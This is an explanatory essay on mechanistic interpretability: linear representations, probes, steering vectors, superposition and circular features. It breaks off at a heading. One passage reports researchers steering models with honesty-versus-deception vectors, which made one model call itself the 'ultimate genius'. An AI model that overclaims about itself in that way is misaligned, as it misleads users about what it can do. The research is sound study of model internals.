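# How neural networks represent abstract concepts: as vectors, as subcircuits, or as mappings between domains

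## What a network stores and computes, and what an abstract concept is

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers set by a training procedure, rather than on rules written by a programmer. Large language models, the networks behind today's chatbots, get these numbers by learning to predict the next piece of a text. During training, they also become able to apply fairly abstract ideas to almost any material. For example, a model can judge whether a statement about chemistry or football is true, give the opposite of a word in several languages, and tell which of two drinks is warmer. The training procedure does not specify how the network should store or compute these ideas.

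Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out how trained networks represent abstract concepts by examining their internal workings. An abstract concept might be a direction in the space of the network's internal states, a piece of computation, or a correspondence that lets the network handle one subject like another. A single experimental result often fits two of these proposals, so they are easier to confuse than they sound. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of what a network contains.

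### Weights, activations and the residual stream

Training sets a network's weights, which stay fixed once training ends. When the network processes an input, it computes intermediate numbers called activations, which differ from one input to the next. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares the weights to a compiled program and the activations to the contents of memory while that program runs. So a concept could be something in the memory or something in the program. The comparison also suggests that weights are hard to interpret in isolation. A line of code such as y = x + 5 is meaningless to someone who doesn't know what x and y stand for, and these variables get their meaning from how the rest of the program uses them.

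Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the computation that follows as a running sum. Every token position has its own vector, called the residual stream, and every layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back in. At any depth, the stream holds the original token vector plus whatever the earlier layers have added. The stream does no processing itself but carries information between layers. It has a few hundred numbers per position in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The list at one layer and one position is an activation vector, and activation space is the space of all such lists. After the last layer, the network converts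 the final vector into a score for every possible next token.

Two kinds of component add to the stream. One is the attention head, which moves information between positions. It computes a weight for the current position and each earlier one, takes the weighted average of their vectors, applies a linear transformation and adds the result to the stream. If "mud" and "fish" appear shortly before the word "bank", heads can carry information from them to the position of "bank", which makes clear that the text is about a river. Each head works with a small subspace of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions.

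A feed-forward layer (also called an MLP layer) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector at that position by a table of weights to get a longer list, typically four times as long. It then applies a nonlinear function to each entry and multiplies the result by a second table to return it to the original length. The entries of the longer list are called neurons. One common nonlinear function, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, so a neuron can stay at zero until a particular combination of inputs appears. A subcircuit is a limited set of weights, heads and neurons that together carry out one identifiable computation.

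### Features and superposition

A feature is a property of the input, such as being in French or mentioning a bridge, that the network encodes in its activations, in whatever form. Stricter definitions have proved hard to find. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which lets in arbitrary mixtures like "cat plus car". The second counts only properties that humans understand, which leaves out anything a protein-folding network may have learned about chemistry that chemists have not. They mostly used the third, "properties to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron", and conceded that it is slightly circular.

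The simplest encoding is a direction, a fixed vector in activation space. The feature's strength is how far an activation vector extends along that direction. Several features can be present at once because their vectors add. Two features with strengths x₁ and x₂ and directions W₁ and W₂ give the activation vector x₁W₁ + x₂W₂. The linear representation hypothesis is that networks encode features in this way, though some versions are much stronger than others. One consideration in its favour is that attention heads and neurons read the residual stream through linear operations, so they can pick out a feature that lies along a direction in a single step.

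A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but text surely has more features than the residual stream has dimensions. One proposed solution is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained a small network to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were usually all present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

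In the pentagon, neighbouring directions lie 72 degrees apart, so a feature at strength 1 also produces interference: a reading of about 0.31 on each neighbour and −0.81 on each of the other two. The ReLU removes the negative readings, and subtracting a small threshold beforehand removes the positive ones too, provided that few features are active together. Higher dimensions can fit many more features with little interference, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. The paper says it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

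Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for directions and groups of components instead. In a space of thousands of dimensions, two unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular by default, so finding two vectors that line up is surprising.

### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a small classifier or regression model that a researcher trains to predict a property from activation vectors. For example, a researcher might train one on the vectors for a thousand true and a thousand false statements, then test whether it can classify new ones. A linear probe essentially learns a direction in the space of activations.

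A probe can find only concepts that researchers thought to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder starts from the activations alone. This second, small network learns to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Researchers then read the texts that activate each direction most strongly to guess what it stands for. The rebuilding is imperfect. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite a case in which inserting an autoencoder with 16 million directions into GPT-4 degraded its text prediction to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. They also point out that the method assumes the linear representation hypothesis. It can return only directions, so its results are awkward evidence in a dispute over whether networks represent concepts that way.

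The remaining methods intervene on the network. Steering means adding a vector to the activations while the network runs and observing how the output changes. The vector is often computed by averaging the activations over texts that express a concept, subtracting the average over texts that do not, and scaling the difference to length one. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (Cowley, Lau and colleagues, 2026) builds its steering vectors this way, from 72 contrasting prompts per concept. Ablation means removing a direction, a subspace or a component and observing what the network can no longer do.

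Patching replaces activations in one run of a model with those from another. For example, a researcher can run a model on "the capital of France is" and on "the capital of Italy is", copy some activations from the Italian run into the French one, and check whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. As Sharkey and colleagues note, this identifies the activations that cause the difference between the two answers. It misses whatever the prompts have in common, such as the fact that the answer should be a city. Much of the search for subcircuits consists of patching one component after another.

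Even when a probe can read a concept from a network's activations, researchers still need to intervene, because activations can contain information that the network doesn't use. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe how probing flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a rich catalogue of what activations contain. Early work largely assumed that networks used this information, according to Yonatan Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021). One way to check is amnesic probing, which deletes the information that a probe has found and then measures the network's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites the main lesson from that method, which is that how well a probe scores need not track how much the information matters to the task.

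Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions between what probes can decode from a single network and what affects its answer. They studied a vision transformer that had learned to count one to ten black shapes without error. This kind of network cuts an image into patches, keeps one vector per patch, and takes its answer from an additional summary vector. They compared an image containing objects A and B with an image containing A alone. In the middle layers, copying A's vector from the two-object run into the one-object run changed the answer from one to two, even though A is in both images and probes could recover the count from such vectors only weakly. In the final layers, probes could read the count from the object patches with over 90% accuracy, but copying those vectors between runs no longer changed the answer.

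The summary vector behaved similarly. Probes could read the count from it by the middle layers, but swapping it changed the answer only in the last layers. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention was still writing to the vector in between. The experiment used one small network and artificial images, and with three or four objects the patched runs often fell short of the full count. Still, it shows that a claim that a network uses some information needs to specify the layer and position.

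Interventions that add or delete vectors can push a network into states it never reaches on ordinary text, and its behavior there may be weak evidence of how it normally works. A vector that steers the network may not be one it normally uses.

### What makes a concept abstract

A concept in a neural network can usefully be called abstract to the extent that a single internal representation serves many surface forms. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a feature that researchers at the AI company Anthropic found in their model Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge under various descriptions, in different languages and in pictures. By this criterion, even a feature for a single bridge is somewhat abstract, though "bridge" is not an abstract word in ordinary speech. Another feature in the same model,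 for transit infrastructure, responds to trains, ferries, tunnels and even wormholes, so it covers different subjects as well as different wordings. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, 2025) adds that the internal representation of a concept such as "antonym" should also stay the same when the format of the question changes, for instance to multiple choice.

Abstract concepts also differ in logical form, and a proposal that works for one form can fail for another. Some concepts are properties that a single subject has or lacks, with truth as the standard example. Some are ordered quantities, such as temperature or size, which place a subject on a scale. Others are relations, such as "same as", which holds between two things, or operations, such as "opposite of" and "next after", which take one thing and return another.

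A direction gives one number per activation vector, which seems to suit a property or a quantity. But Beckmann and Queloz warn that a feature's strength may reflect how prominent the topic is in the text rather than how much of the property the subject has. For example, a long passage about thermometers in a cool cellar could score high on a direction that someone has labelled "warm".

A list of active features cannot represent a relation on its own, because it does not record which item has which role. "The tea is warmer than the coffee" and "the coffee is warmer than the tea" both produce the same list (tea, coffee, warmer). *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) calls the view of activations as such lists a "bag of features" and examines what structure it might leave out.

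Operations can break the simplest vector proposal by arithmetic alone. Suppose that adding one fixed vector turned "hot" into "cold". Adding it again would have to turn "cold" back into "hot", since each is the opposite of the other, and only a vector of zeros does that. (A vector might still set off a procedure that finds opposites, but that is a different proposal.)

### Three accounts of "warmer than"

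"Warmer than" is a good test case because it relies on an ordered quantity and applies to subjects with little else in common. Cowley and colleagues pair descriptions of water with Celsius temperatures, such as icy water with 1 °C and boiling water with 100 °C. A domain is a set of related items, such as the water descriptions, together with the relations among them. What inside the network lets it treat "warmer" as the same idea across the two domains, water descriptions and temperatures?

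On the vector account, activation space contains one "warmer" direction that all subjects share. The steps from icy water to boiling water and from 1 °C to 100 °C both run along it. The network can compare two things just by computing which lies further along this direction. In Olah's terms, the concept is then something in memory. A researcher who found the direction using water words should be able to use it unchanged on temperatures, soups or climates.

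On the subcircuit account, the concept is part of the computation the network performs. The weights implement a comparison routine in which attention heads bring information about the two items to one position, and neurons there compute which is warmer. The concept is general because the network uses the same routine for many different subjects. Ablating the routine should break comparisons of every kind but leave intact what the network has stored about each item separately, such as the fact that water boils at 100 °C.

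In the mapping account, the water words have the same pattern of similarities among themselves as the temperatures do, though the two groups may lie in quite different parts of activation space. A simple map can therefore carry one group onto the other, taking icy water to 1 °C and boiling water to 100 °C, and any relation among the temperatures then also holds among the corresponding water words. This account requires neither a shared direction nor a dedicated routine.

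In a toy example with two-number vectors, icy, warm and boiling water are at (1, 0), (2, 0) and (4, 0), and 1 °C, 35 °C and 100 °C are at (0, 1), (0, 2) and (0, 4). The step from icy to boiling is (3, 0) and the step from 1 °C to 100 °C is (0, 3). These steps are at right angles, so the domains share no "warmer" step, but swapping the two coordinates maps each water word to its temperature. This example therefore fits the mapping account but not the vector account. Yet a probe trained on both groups together can learn the direction (1, 1), which orders each group correctly from cold to hot and so looks like a universal direction for warmth. A probe trained only on the water words would learn (1, 0) and give every temperature a reading of zero.

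The accounts can also be true at the same time. A comparison routine needs its inputs in some format, and a shared direction would be a convenient one. Or the network might map water words onto temperatures and then run a routine it learned for numbers. The accounts differ most clearly when the network learns something about a new subject, for example that blue stars are hotter than red ones. On the vector account, it has to place the stars along its existing "warmer" direction. On the subcircuit account, it has to route them into the existing routine. On the mapping account, it has to give the star colours the same arrangement as the temperatures, with blue at the hot end.

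## The vector account: a concept as a direction

Elhage and colleagues' 2022 paper on superposition popularized the vector account with its statement that neural networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted five papers that had used the hypothesis's name by the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025. Many of these papers don't test the hypothesis and cite it only to justify a method, such as a linear probe or a sparse autoencoder.

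The 2022 wording doesn't specify how many features it covers. Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished a weak version, in which some or many of the features a network uses are directions, from a strong version, in which all or at least the vast majority are. Smith thought the weak version well supported but the strong one speculative, because finding many features that are directions is little evidence about the rest. Days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle, look like an exception.

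In a later review of *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith wrote that "is wrong" would have made a better title. He was especially sceptical of an assumption often made alongside the strong version, that each direction has a single meaning a person could understand. He argued that if a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, we still have to explain how the feature understands the concept.

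Even for a single concept, "represented as a direction" can mean several things. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three senses:

- Subspace: changing the concept always moves the vector the same way, so the step from "man" to "woman" is parallel to the step from "king" to "queen".
- Measurement: a linear probe can read the concept, for example the probability that the output will be in French.
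- Intervention: adding a fixed vector changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone, so the output switches from English to French but is still about the same man.

For "warmer", the three senses require one shared step, one shared probe and one shared steering vector for water, soup and climates alike.

### Arithmetic with words

The oldest evidence concerns the subspace sense. It comes from word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers learned from the words that tend to appear near it. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that simple arithmetic on such vectors could complete analogies. Suppose that each vector has just two numbers:

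| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| man | (1, −1) |
| woman | (1, 1) |
| king | (4, −1) |
| queen | (4.2, 0.8) |
| princess | (2.5, 1) |

To answer "man is to woman as king is to what?", we compute king − man + woman = (4 − 1 + 1, −1 + 1 + 1) = (4, 1). No word has exactly this vector, so we pick the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to it. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. "Queen" scores 0.998, "princess" 0.991 and "king" itself 0.882. The method works here because the step from man to woman, (0, 2), is almost parallel to the step from king to queen, (0.2, 1.8).

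A right answer is only limited evidence that the steps are parallel. If the step from "man" to "woman" were very short, the sum would be close to "king", and a test that excludes "king" as an answer could return "queen" just because it is the nearest neighbour of "king".

The method's accuracy also depends heavily on the choice of analogies. GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, reached 75% accuracy on one analogy test but less than 30% on BATS, a larger test that Anna Gladkova and colleagues introduced in 2016. Lee and colleagues conclude from this that the results depend on the vectors, the test data and the relations involved. So some relations do correspond to a roughly constant step, but we can't assume this for a relation that nobody has checked.

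Word vectors are also unsuited to the study of many abstract concepts. A word such as "bad" has the same vector in every sentence, including "Not too bad actually", an example from *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025). Truth isn't a property of a word, so researchers who want a direction for truth need activation vectors, which depend on the whole text so far.

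### How reading and writing a concept are related

Park and colleagues proved that their three senses are connected, at least at the last step of a language model. At that step the model has a vector λ for the text so far and an output vector γ for every word in its vocabulary. The probability of a word is proportional to exp(λ·γ), where the dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Dividing the probability of "queen" by that of "king" and taking the logarithm gives

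log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)).

The subspace sense therefore implies the measurement sense. If all the male–female word pairs differ along one direction, that direction also works as a probe. Its dot product with λ gives the log-odds of the female word over the male one, up to a scale factor that can vary from pair to pair.

Steering a concept can require a different direction from reading it. Suppose the output direction for male-to-female is (1, 0) and the one for English-to-French is (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to λ raises the log-odds of the female word by 1, but it also raises the log-odds of French by 1. Adding (1, −1) raises the first by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. Gender can therefore be read along (1, 0), but changing it without affecting language requires moving along (1, −1). Steering with a probe's direction may change other concepts too.

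Park and colleagues bring the two directions together by changing how we measure angles. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary while the other stays fixed. Gender and English-versus-French qualify, as "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" show, whereas English-to-French and English-to-Russian do not. A causal inner product is a measure of angle and length under which causally separable concepts are always at right angles. They propose

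⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ′,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the output vectors across the vocabulary. In effect, this stretches and skews the space until the word vectors spread out equally in every direction. If a causal inner product exists, the direction for reading a concept and the direction for changing it coincide under it.

Ordinary angles between concept directions have no special status. Multiplying every output vector by an invertible matrix, and every context vector by the inverse of its transpose, leaves all the model's probabilities unchanged but can make perpendicular concept directions nearly parallel. Training depends only on the probabilities, so it does not favor one version of the space over another. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls the hypothesis "not one hypothesis but a family" and builds on this point to classify its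 versions by which representations they treat as the same.

Other formulas also satisfy the theory, and Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing this one. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, they found directions for gender, translation and country–capital pairs, among others, but not for the relation between a part and its whole. A later paper by Park et al., *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extends the theory to concepts with no natural opposite, such as whether the output is about an animal. It represents categories as polytopes, or flat-sided shapes, and estimates vectors for more than 900 concepts.

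The geometry is weaker evidence than the theorems suggest. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the right angles and polytopes appear almost everywhere, even where they shouldn't. Since unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular by default, a right angle between two concepts is not evidence that the model has organised them that way.

### Looking for the right concept

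A failed search for a direction can also mislead. OthelloGPT is a transformer trained on records of moves in the board game Othello. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) used linear probes to read the state of the board from its activations. According to Lee and colleagues, probes that classified stones as black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy. Probes that classified them as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, reached 99% at the fourth layer.

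For example, suppose that for each stone the network stores a number m, which is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and a number t, which is +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. A stone is black when m and t have the same sign, so the black cases lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the white ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). These are opposite corners of a square, and no straight line separates the black corners from the white ones. A linear probe for colour must therefore misclassify at least one of these cases, though another linear probe can read "mine" directly from m.

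"Mine" is also the more useful concept for the network's task, since the rules for placing a stone are the same for both players. Similarly, a model with no general "warmer" direction might have one for "warmer than usual for this kind of thing". But this makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because a defender can say of any failed probe that it tested for the wrong concept.

### From probes and steering to a direction

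The usual argument for the vector account combines two kinds of experiment:

1. A linear probe reads the concept from the activations, including on material it was not trained on.
2. Adding a vector for the concept changes the model's behaviour in the expected way.
3. So the network represents the concept as a direction.

Successful probing and steering don't prove that a network represents a concept as a direction, because the network may not use what the probe reads, and the steering vector may be one of many that would work. Lee and colleagues therefore separate whether a representation has formed, which probes can establish, from whether the network uses it, which requires an intervention on that same representation. They also want each claim to specify a model, layer, feature and test data. By that standard, a probing result from one layer and a steering result from another are separate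 findings.

Truth is a good test of the first premise because the concept should apply to any subject. Lee and colleagues cite *The Geometry of Truth* (Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, 2024) among the studies that find linear separation is clearest in a model's intermediate layers. In 2025, Nguyen and Leng reported linear representations of truthfulness and honesty in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. That same year, Isha Agarwal and colleagues examined truthfulness, hallucination, persuasion, pessimism, refusal and sycophancy. In one 28-layer model, probing and steering worked best at the fifteenth layer.

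These results show that a probe can tell true statements from false ones in the material researchers tested it on, but not whether it detects truth in general. Park and colleagues point out that if French texts were disproportionately about men, a probe for French could learn to rely partly on gender. Similarly, a truth probe trained on statements about cities could learn to rely on whether a city and a country often appear together.

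The natural check is to train the probe on one subject and test it on another. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, derive how well this should work. Let α be the cosine similarity between the step from false to true in, say, chemistry and the same step in football. Under mild assumptions, a probe trained on chemistry makes errors on football at a rate of about

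Φ(−α‖u‖ / 2σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, ‖u‖ is the length of the football step and σ is the spread of the football statements along the probe's direction. If the step is four times the spread, perfect alignment gives an error rate of 2.3%. With α = 0.5 the rate is 16%, and with α = 0 the probe is guessing. These figures also assume that someone has moved the probe's threshold to the midpoint of the football statements, so a probe used without that adjustment could do worse.

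So the question "is there a truth direction?" needn't have a yes-or-no answer. According to Yang and colleagues, alignment seldom becomes perfect in realistic settings, so we should expect a truth probe to get gradually worse as the subject matter moves away from its training data. An average score over several similar datasets could hide this decline.

### Vectors from stories

*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of both premises so far, covering 1,036 pairs of opposing concepts relevant to AI safety, such as honesty and deception or compassion and cruelty. It extends a method that Sofroniew and colleagues introduced earlier that year for emotion vectors. A language model writes pairs of stories that share a setting, with one expressing a concept and the other its opposite. The concept vector is, as usual, the difference between the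 average activations on the two sets of stories. The study used about two million stories in five languages and ten genres, and cost roughly $500 in total.

The vectors generalised very well within this material. The researchers measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen story about the concept scores higher than one about its opposite (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). When they left out a language and tested on it, the median AUROC was at least 0.997. Leaving out a genre made even less difference. They then searched 128,000 chat exchanges and as many web texts for natural examples. For every concept pair, in each of the three model families, a second language model confirmed at least one of the passages with the most extreme scores, and for nearly all the pairs it confirmed 16 or more. This is good evidence that the vectors pick up something real outside the stories, but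 the search covered only the most extreme scores, so it doesn't measure how many examples the vectors miss.

A probe's success doesn't show that it has found *the* direction for a concept, because quite different directions can classify well. With only eight stories on each side, the vectors separated new stories with a median AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93. Yet two vectors for the same concept, each from a different set of eight stories, had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47, or an angle of more than 60 degrees. With 128 stories on each side, the similarity rose to between 0.91 and 0.93, and vectors from two halves of the full set agreed almost exactly.

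Even the stable vector depends on which contrast is used to define it. Honesty contrasted with deception is a different feature from honesty about one's limits contrasted with overclaiming, and can give a different direction. Scherbakov and colleagues therefore treat the contrasting pair as the unit and say that a concept alone does not specify a vector. That seems right to me as a method, but it weakens the idea that the network has a single "honesty" direction. Honesty in a story also isn't quite the same as truth, since a story about a liar contains many true sentences.

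The same vectors also steered the models. The researchers added each vector at every position of the response to prompts that touched on a concept without favouring either side. A language model then rated each response from 0 to 2 on how strongly it expressed the concept, on relevance and on fluency. At the best settings, the combined scores averaged 1.24 for Qwen3-8B, 1.27 for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.18 for Gemma 2 9B. When a user asked Qwen to argue that it was better than similar systems, adding one vector made it bring up its limitations, and adding the reverse vector made it call itself the "ultimate genius".

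### When steering is unreliable

These averages support the second premise, but they are consistent with many failures on individual prompts. Braun studied such failures in a master's thesis, using Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 datasets of two-way multiple-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. The steering vectors came from differences between activations on answers that matched a behaviour and answers that did not. They often worked on average, but the size of the effect varied a lot between questions, and earlier studies had found that steering sometimes pushed individual answers the wrong way.

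Behaviours could be steered more reliably when the individual differences between matching and non-matching training activations pointed in similar directions. Steering was also more reliable when the two groups of activations separated cleanly along the average difference vector. The vector account would lead us to expect this, since a concept that is one direction should produce the same difference in every example. The results also suggest that many of the behaviours researchers try to steer don't correspond to a single consistent direction.

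Braun also compared seven kinds of training prompt. For the same behaviour, they produced vectors that pointed in different directions but performed about equally well. In his view, steering is unreliable when a single direction cannot approximate the behaviour's representation. That's plausible, but examples could also agree poorly because the concept was badly chosen, as with the black and white stones in Othello, or because the dataset lumps several behaviours together.

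### How context moves a word

*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) bears on how much the differences behind a steering vector disagree in general. The study used 23 base models, which lack the later training that turns models into assistants. For the part about context, the researchers put each of about 1,000 English words in a neutral sentence ("Thinking of the following concept: ...") and in five others, which directed attention to its category, its sensory properties, a typical situation, the feelings it evokes or general knowledge about it. A word's displacement is its vector in one of these five sentences minus its vector in the neutral one.

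Asking for feelings moved each word in its own direction and by its own amount. If it had only added a "feelings" vector, every word would have had the same displacement. The first principal component, the direction that accounts for the most variation among the displacements, explained only 7.3% to 14.6% of that variation across all the models and the three depths that the researchers examined.

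Hu and colleagues also measured the angle between each word's displacement and the average displacement. The mean squared angle was 0.43 to 0.75 square radians, which corresponds to a typical angle of about 38 to 50 degrees. Unrelated vectors would be about 90 degrees apart. This partly supports the vector account, because the words share a shift in a common direction, though individual words deviate from it substantially. Principal component analysis usually subtracts the average first, which would explain how both results can hold. A single steering vector is a useful approximation because it can capture the common shift, but it misses what is particular to each word.

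In the four models for which the paper gives detailed results, abstract words deviated more from the average direction than concrete ones, with correlations between concreteness and deviation of −0.21 to −0.41. Words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less, with correlations of −0.22 to −0.32. Both correlations were modest but held at every depth. The first is a problem for attempts to find directions for abstract concepts in particular, because the words that express them respond least uniformly to a change of context.

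Different models also shared the pattern. The researchers predicted how a word would move in one model by averaging how other words moved in that model, giving more weight to those that moved more like it in a second model, Qwen2.5-7B. The predictions clearly beat two random baselines in all three models tested. Agreement with the largest Qwen model also rose with a model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (r = 0.78), and much less clearly with its size (r = 0.31). Models therefore share which words move alike, regardless of the absolute directions, and this is closer to the mapping account than to the vector account.

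The study used only English words and short, artificial prompts, and its five contexts are ways of thinking about a word rather than concepts such as truth or warmth. The results count against treating a concept as one vector that stays the same from sentence to sentence. They don't rule out a truth direction, because a word's vector could change in a complicated way while its value along that direction stayed the same.

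### Why training might produce directions

One explanation for parallel steps starts from the last step of the network, where each word's probability is proportional to exp(λ·γ), with λ the context vector and γ the word's vector. Suppose that in every context the odds of "queen" over "king" equal the odds of "woman" over "man". Then λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)) must equal λ·(γ(woman) − γ(man)) for every λ. If the context vectors span the whole space, the two differences must be the same vector. The parallel steps then follow from how the network turns vectors into probabilities, even if the training procedure doesn't specifically encourage them.

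Real text often violates this assumption, for example in discussions of chess or rock bands. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang et al., 2024) gives a more general theory, in which the softmax function (which converts scores into probabilities) and the standard training objective together promote linear structure. According to Yang and colleagues, this theory predicts perfect alignment once training has converged. Alignment in trained networks is usually imperfect, and it can rise and then fall during training.

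Yang and colleagues built a model simple enough to solve exactly. It is a two-layer network without nonlinear functions, and its inputs have two properties, shape and colour. Their measure α is the cosine similarity between the step from circle to square among red things and the same step among blue things. The steps differ to the extent that shape and colour interact, i.e. that being square means something different for a red object than for a blue one. Let ν be the strength of this interaction relative to the strength of shape itself, with one value for the inputs and one for the outputs that the network must learn to produce. At the end of training,

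α = (1 − √(ν_inputs × ν_outputs)) / (1 + √(ν_inputs × ν_outputs)).

If either value is zero, α is 1 and the network has a perfect shape direction. This happens when the network must label shape and colour separately. If the inputs have ν = 1, the shape steps in the raw data are at right angles, but training with ν = 0.04 for the outputs still raises α to 0.67. The steps are then well aligned but far from sharing a single direction.

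For "warmer", we can replace shape with hot versus cold, and colour with water words versus Celsius temperatures. The theory then predicts a shared direction to the extent that warmth plays the same role in the training task in both domains. A model trained only to predict "steam" after boiling water and "fever" after 39 °C would be less likely to develop one.

In this theory, deeper networks align their concepts better, but the nonlinear functions inside each layer weaken the alignment. Yang and colleagues found signs of this weakening in the language model Gemma 4 and the image model DINOv3, and removing nonlinearities helped probes transfer to new material. However, the exact solutions depend on the strong simplifying assumptions that there are only two concepts, the data are symmetrical, and the final layer is always perfectly adjusted to the rest.

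The theories of Park and of Jiang also cover only the last layer, because both define the model by its final step. Yet Lee and colleagues stress that experiments tend to find the clearest directions in the middle of the network, including those for sentiment, political perspective and the contents of an Othello board. Most of the clearly nonlinear representations in their survey come from the last layer, where the theories predict linear ones. They list this as an open problem. The training text may also cause linear structure. Jack Merullo and colleagues (2025) found that a relation such as country–capital tends to become linear when its two sides often appear together, but so far this is a correlation.

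### How many features directions can hold

The strong version of the hypothesis also requires that a network can store all its features. The pentagon example showed that a network can store more directions than it has dimensions if few of them are active at once. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) works out how many features can fit, and the answer depends on whether they must only be linearly represented or also linearly accessible. Linear representation means that the activation vector is a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. Linear accessibility means that a linear probe can recover each strength from that sum.

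Suppose there are m possible features, of which at most k are active at any time. If the network can use any method to recover them, a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k) is enough. For linear probes, Garg and colleagues prove that a number proportional to k² log m is enough, and that it can't be made much smaller. With ten times as many active features, a network therefore needs roughly ten times as many dimensions if it can use any method, and close to a hundred times as many if the probes must be linear.

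The square comes from interference. With k features active, each overlap has to be smaller than about 1/k of the error we can tolerate. Two random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, so getting below 1/k takes about k² dimensions. The factor log m allows for the largest overlaps among so many features.

For a fixed number k of features active at once, the total number of features can still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the vector account doesn't run out of room when k is small. The vectors that represent features can overlap heavily with one another, as long as each probe is nearly perpendicular to the vectors for the other features. Adding a threshold and a nonlinear function to the probes, which makes them more like real network neurons, doesn't raise the limit by much. The theorem shows only that a suitable arrangement exists, and training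 may not find it. A passage that involves hundreds of concepts at once would also need far more dimensions than one that involves ten.

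## Concepts that take up circles, curves and regions

Garg and colleagues counted features that each have one strength along one direction. The days of the week fit this format badly. If a direction ran from Monday at 1 to Sunday at 7, Sunday and Monday would be farthest apart, even though Monday comes right after Sunday. A circle places every day next to both of its neighbours, but it takes up two dimensions. So if a network arranges the days in a circle, at least one of its features needs more than one direction.

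### When a feature needs two dimensions

A critic could describe the circle as two ordinary features, a horizontal coordinate and a vertical one. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, give a test for whether such a split is legitimate. A feature, for them, is any function that assigns a fixed number of coordinates to each input on which it is active. It is reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits it in one of these ways:

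- The parts are statistically independent, so knowing one tells us nothing about the other. The latitude and longitude of places might be an example.
- The parts don't occur together. A network might have one number for each breed of dog, with only one of them above zero at a time.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation makes its coordinates independent or stops them from occurring together. Points spread evenly around the unit circle form such a feature. When the horizontal coordinate is 1, the vertical one must be 0, so the two aren't independent. Both are nonzero at most points, so they occur together. Rotating the axes changes neither fact, because the rotated circle is the same circle.

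Real activations never meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. The first is how much information each coordinate carries about the other, measured at the rotation that minimises it. The second is the largest share of points that lie within a thin band around a straight line. An irreducible feature should score high on the first and low on the second. Both scores are purely statistical, so they can't show whether the network uses the feature as a unit.

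Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find candidates, even though these return only directions. Two directions would be enough to rebuild a circle, but both would be active at most points, and the autoencoder's training penalises that. It tends to learn many similar directions instead, each covering a stretch of the circle. The researchers therefore grouped the autoencoder's directions by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and examined the resulting shapes.

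In GPT-2, this method found a ring of days and a ring of months, both in calendar order, and an ordered arc of the years of the twentieth century. Out of 1,000 groups ranked by a combination of the two scores, the days came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. Mistral 7B also had rings for days and months. The researchers found few other shapes they could interpret, and they don't know whether such features are rare or the method misses them, for instance because most have more than two dimensions.

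### Friday plus four days

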